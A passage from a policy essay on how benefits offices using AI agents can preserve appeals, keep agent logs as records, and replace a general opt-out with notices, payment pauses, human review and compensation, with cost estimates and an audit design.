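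An office could produce that kind of explanation for an agent's decision by running the claim again with one fact changed. It would need several runs, because an agent may take different steps each time. If the agent suspended the payment in 17 of 20 runs with the pay slips misfiled, but in only one of 20 with them in the right place, the claimant would have a good idea of what went wrong. This seems more reliable than asking the model for its reasons, but it works only if the office has kept the file as it was on the day of the decision and can still run the same version of the model.

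### What an appeal needs

American claimants also have rights that don't come from OMB. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a welfare office had to offer recipients a hearing before ending their payments, and to tell them its reasons. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. The court weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. OMB said its practices supplemented such rights and couldn't waive them, and both memos let agencies extend an existing appeals process to cover AI. So the woman with two employers could very likely appeal, but it's less certain that she could win, because that depends on what she and the reviewer can find out.

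She first needs a notice she can check. She would learn very little from "We used AI to assess your claim", but "We stopped your payment because wage records show two employers in May and we have no pay slips from you" would let her see the error at once, since she posted the pay slips three weeks ago. She should also learn about the agent, partly so that she can ask for a person to look at the original documents. OMB used to require that the notice also include a way to contact the agency and, where applicable, information on the right to appeal. It rejected a single detailed template for all agencies because government decisions vary so much.

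The reviewer then needs to know what the agent did and failed to do. OMB accepted in 2024 that an exact explanation of an AI decision may not be possible, and suggested describing the data the AI relied on, its design and the wider process. That description would leave out the steps an agent took. A reviewer with only the finished file would be no more able to spot the mistake than the official who signed the suspension. To find it, the reviewer needs a record showing that the pay slips arrived and where the agent put them.

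The office also has to be able to undo the effects of what the agent did. Restoring the payment won't be enough if the agent has told another department about suspected fraud or asked a former employer for information. To correct those effects, a reviewer needs a list of everyone the agent contacted. If the recipient was charged late fees on her rent because the payment stopped, the office can't reverse them through its own systems.

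### What the office has to keep

A federal benefits office might not have those records when she appeals. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued on 21 August, explains that using an AI platform doesn't by itself create federal records, which agencies may destroy only under an approved schedule. Whether something is a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it in a decision, circulating it or saving it in its own systems. The agency has not necessarily "received" AI-generated text that stays on the vendor's platform.

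Even a federal record may be short-lived. An agency can destroy a "transitory" record when the agency no longer needs it, and an "intermediary" record after creating the record that follows. The table shows how these rules apply to the woman's claim.

| What the agent leaves behind | Likely treatment | What it would show on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| The letter asking for pay slips | A record | What the office asked for, and when |
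| Wage data saved in her file | A record | The two employers |
| Search results left on the vendor's platform | Perhaps not a record | Whether the agent looked for the date she left her old job |
| Notes the agent used to write its summary | Perhaps an intermediary record | That the agent had seen the pay slips |
| The log of all 40 actions | A record if the office captures it and uses it for official business | When the pay slips arrived and where they went |

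The benefits office would probably keep the evidence against the claimant but could lose the evidence that the agent had made a mistake. The National Archives did not intend this. Its memo requires agencies' policies to protect the legal and financial rights of people affected by the government, and one of the main signs that material is a record is that officials relied on it to make decisions. A careful lawyer at the office could therefore conclude that the full log of any claim ending in a suspension is a record. But each agency decides for itself, and none of the five common uses in the memo (answering research questions, summarising documents, drafting, transcribing meetings and revising text) involves an agent that acts on someone's case. The Archives said it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

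The logs would be cheap to store. If the agent processes about 300,000 tokens per claim, at roughly four characters each, a full record takes up 1.2 megabytes. Records for 365,000 claims a year would take up less than 440 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Privacy is a bigger concern, because the logs would hold a great deal about people's incomes and health. The office could restrict access to them and delete them once the time for appeals had passed. The AI Act generally requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

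### What could replace the opt-out

A general opt-out doesn't protect people from agents very well, but several other safeguards might provide some of the missing protection. One is to notify people of each consequential act. Limiting notice to those acts avoids sending someone 40 notices about one claim, and if an agent suspends 40 payments a day, it is easy to send a good notice about each. A footnote in OMB's 2024 memo partly covered this by asking agencies to notify people, wherever feasible, before the AI took an action that significantly affected them. Notice doesn't help someone who has moved or can't read the letter, and it must also be triggered when the agent fails to act. For example, the office handling claims could write to every applicant who has waited 30 days and pass the claim to a caseworker.

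A right to a fresh human decision after the agent has acted takes much less staff time than an opt-out. If a quarter of the people with suspended payments asked for one and each review took half an hour, the office would need five hours of casework a day, compared with 33 for the opt-out. The caseworker would also be reviewing a specific dispute rather than a routine claim. But the claimant has to ask for the review, and she goes without her payments in the meantime.

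A pause deals with that problem. The agent could propose a suspension, but the payment would continue for 14 days or until someone decided an appeal. Parts of the American system already work this way. People who receive Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, can generally keep their payments during a first appeal if they file it within ten days of getting the notice.

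Suppose benefits are $300 a week and five of the 40 daily suspensions are wrong. During a 14-day pause, the office would pay $600 to each of the 35 people whose payments it was right to stop, or $21,000 for each day's suspensions. That is $4,200 for every wrongly suspended person the pause protects, less whatever the office recovers. Some governments would think this too much. Having an official check all 40 suspensions within two days would cut the cost from $21,000 to about $3,000, and would also help people who never open the letter. A pause would not help an applicant who is still waiting for a first payment.

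Compensation can cover harm that reversing an action doesn't undo, and it could reach people the agency doesn't normally deal with, such as the man with the same name. There are precedents. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people whom MIDAS had falsely accused of unemployment fraud. The Dutch government offered at least €30,000 each to parents it had wronged in the childcare benefits scandal. With a fixed sum, claimants wouldn't have to prove which late fee the agent caused. At $500 for each wrongful suspension, the benefits agency would pay about $910,000 a year if it found them all. That would give it a reason to improve the agent but also a reason not to look for mistakes, so someone outside the agency should count them. Since OMB's memos create no rights for the public, a federal scheme would probably need a statute.

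These safeguards mostly depend on one another. A right to a fresh decision does little for someone who got no notice, and a pause without a proper review only delays the mistake. If an agency could make only one change, the pause with an official's check is probably the best choice, because it is the only one that both works before the money stops and doesn't rely on the claimant to act.

### What appeals data could show

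Counting successful appeals would mislead an agency. Suppose that over 100 days the agent suspends payments to 4,000 people, 500 of them wrongly. One in five of those wrongly suspended appeals, one in 20 of the others appeals, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The office then receives 275 appeals and upholds 100, so its count misses the 400 people who were wrongly suspended and didn't appeal.

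| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful appeals as a share of all appeals | 36% |
| Successful appeals as a share of all suspensions | 2.5% |
| Suspensions that were actually wrong | 12.5% |

A critic would quote the first figure, and the agency would quote the second. To find the third, reviewers have to check suspensions that nobody appealed. For each mistake, they should also record the cause, how long the person went without money, whether she knew an agent had handled her claim, and which version of the model the agent was running on. If few people who write in Spanish appeal, but the audit finds as many mistakes in their claims as in others, the notices are not working for them.

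An agency could then compare the substitutes by randomly assigning suspensions to the ordinary letter, a letter that lists the facts and the agent's part, an automatic fresh decision, or a 14-day pause with the ordinary letter. With 1,000 suspensions in each group, about 125 per group would be wrong, which is more than the 80 or so that a standard test needs to detect a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of mistakes that get corrected. The agency would weigh that share against the days people went unpaid, the money it paid out on correct suspensions and the staff hours spent. Checking all 4,000 suspensions for mistakes would take about 1,000 hours at 15 minutes each.

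The reviewers would know that some people were going without money because of mistaken suspensions, and it would be wrong to wait until the end of the trial to report them. They could check each suspension 30 days after it took effect, record whether the safeguard had already corrected it, and restore the payment with arrears if it hadn't.
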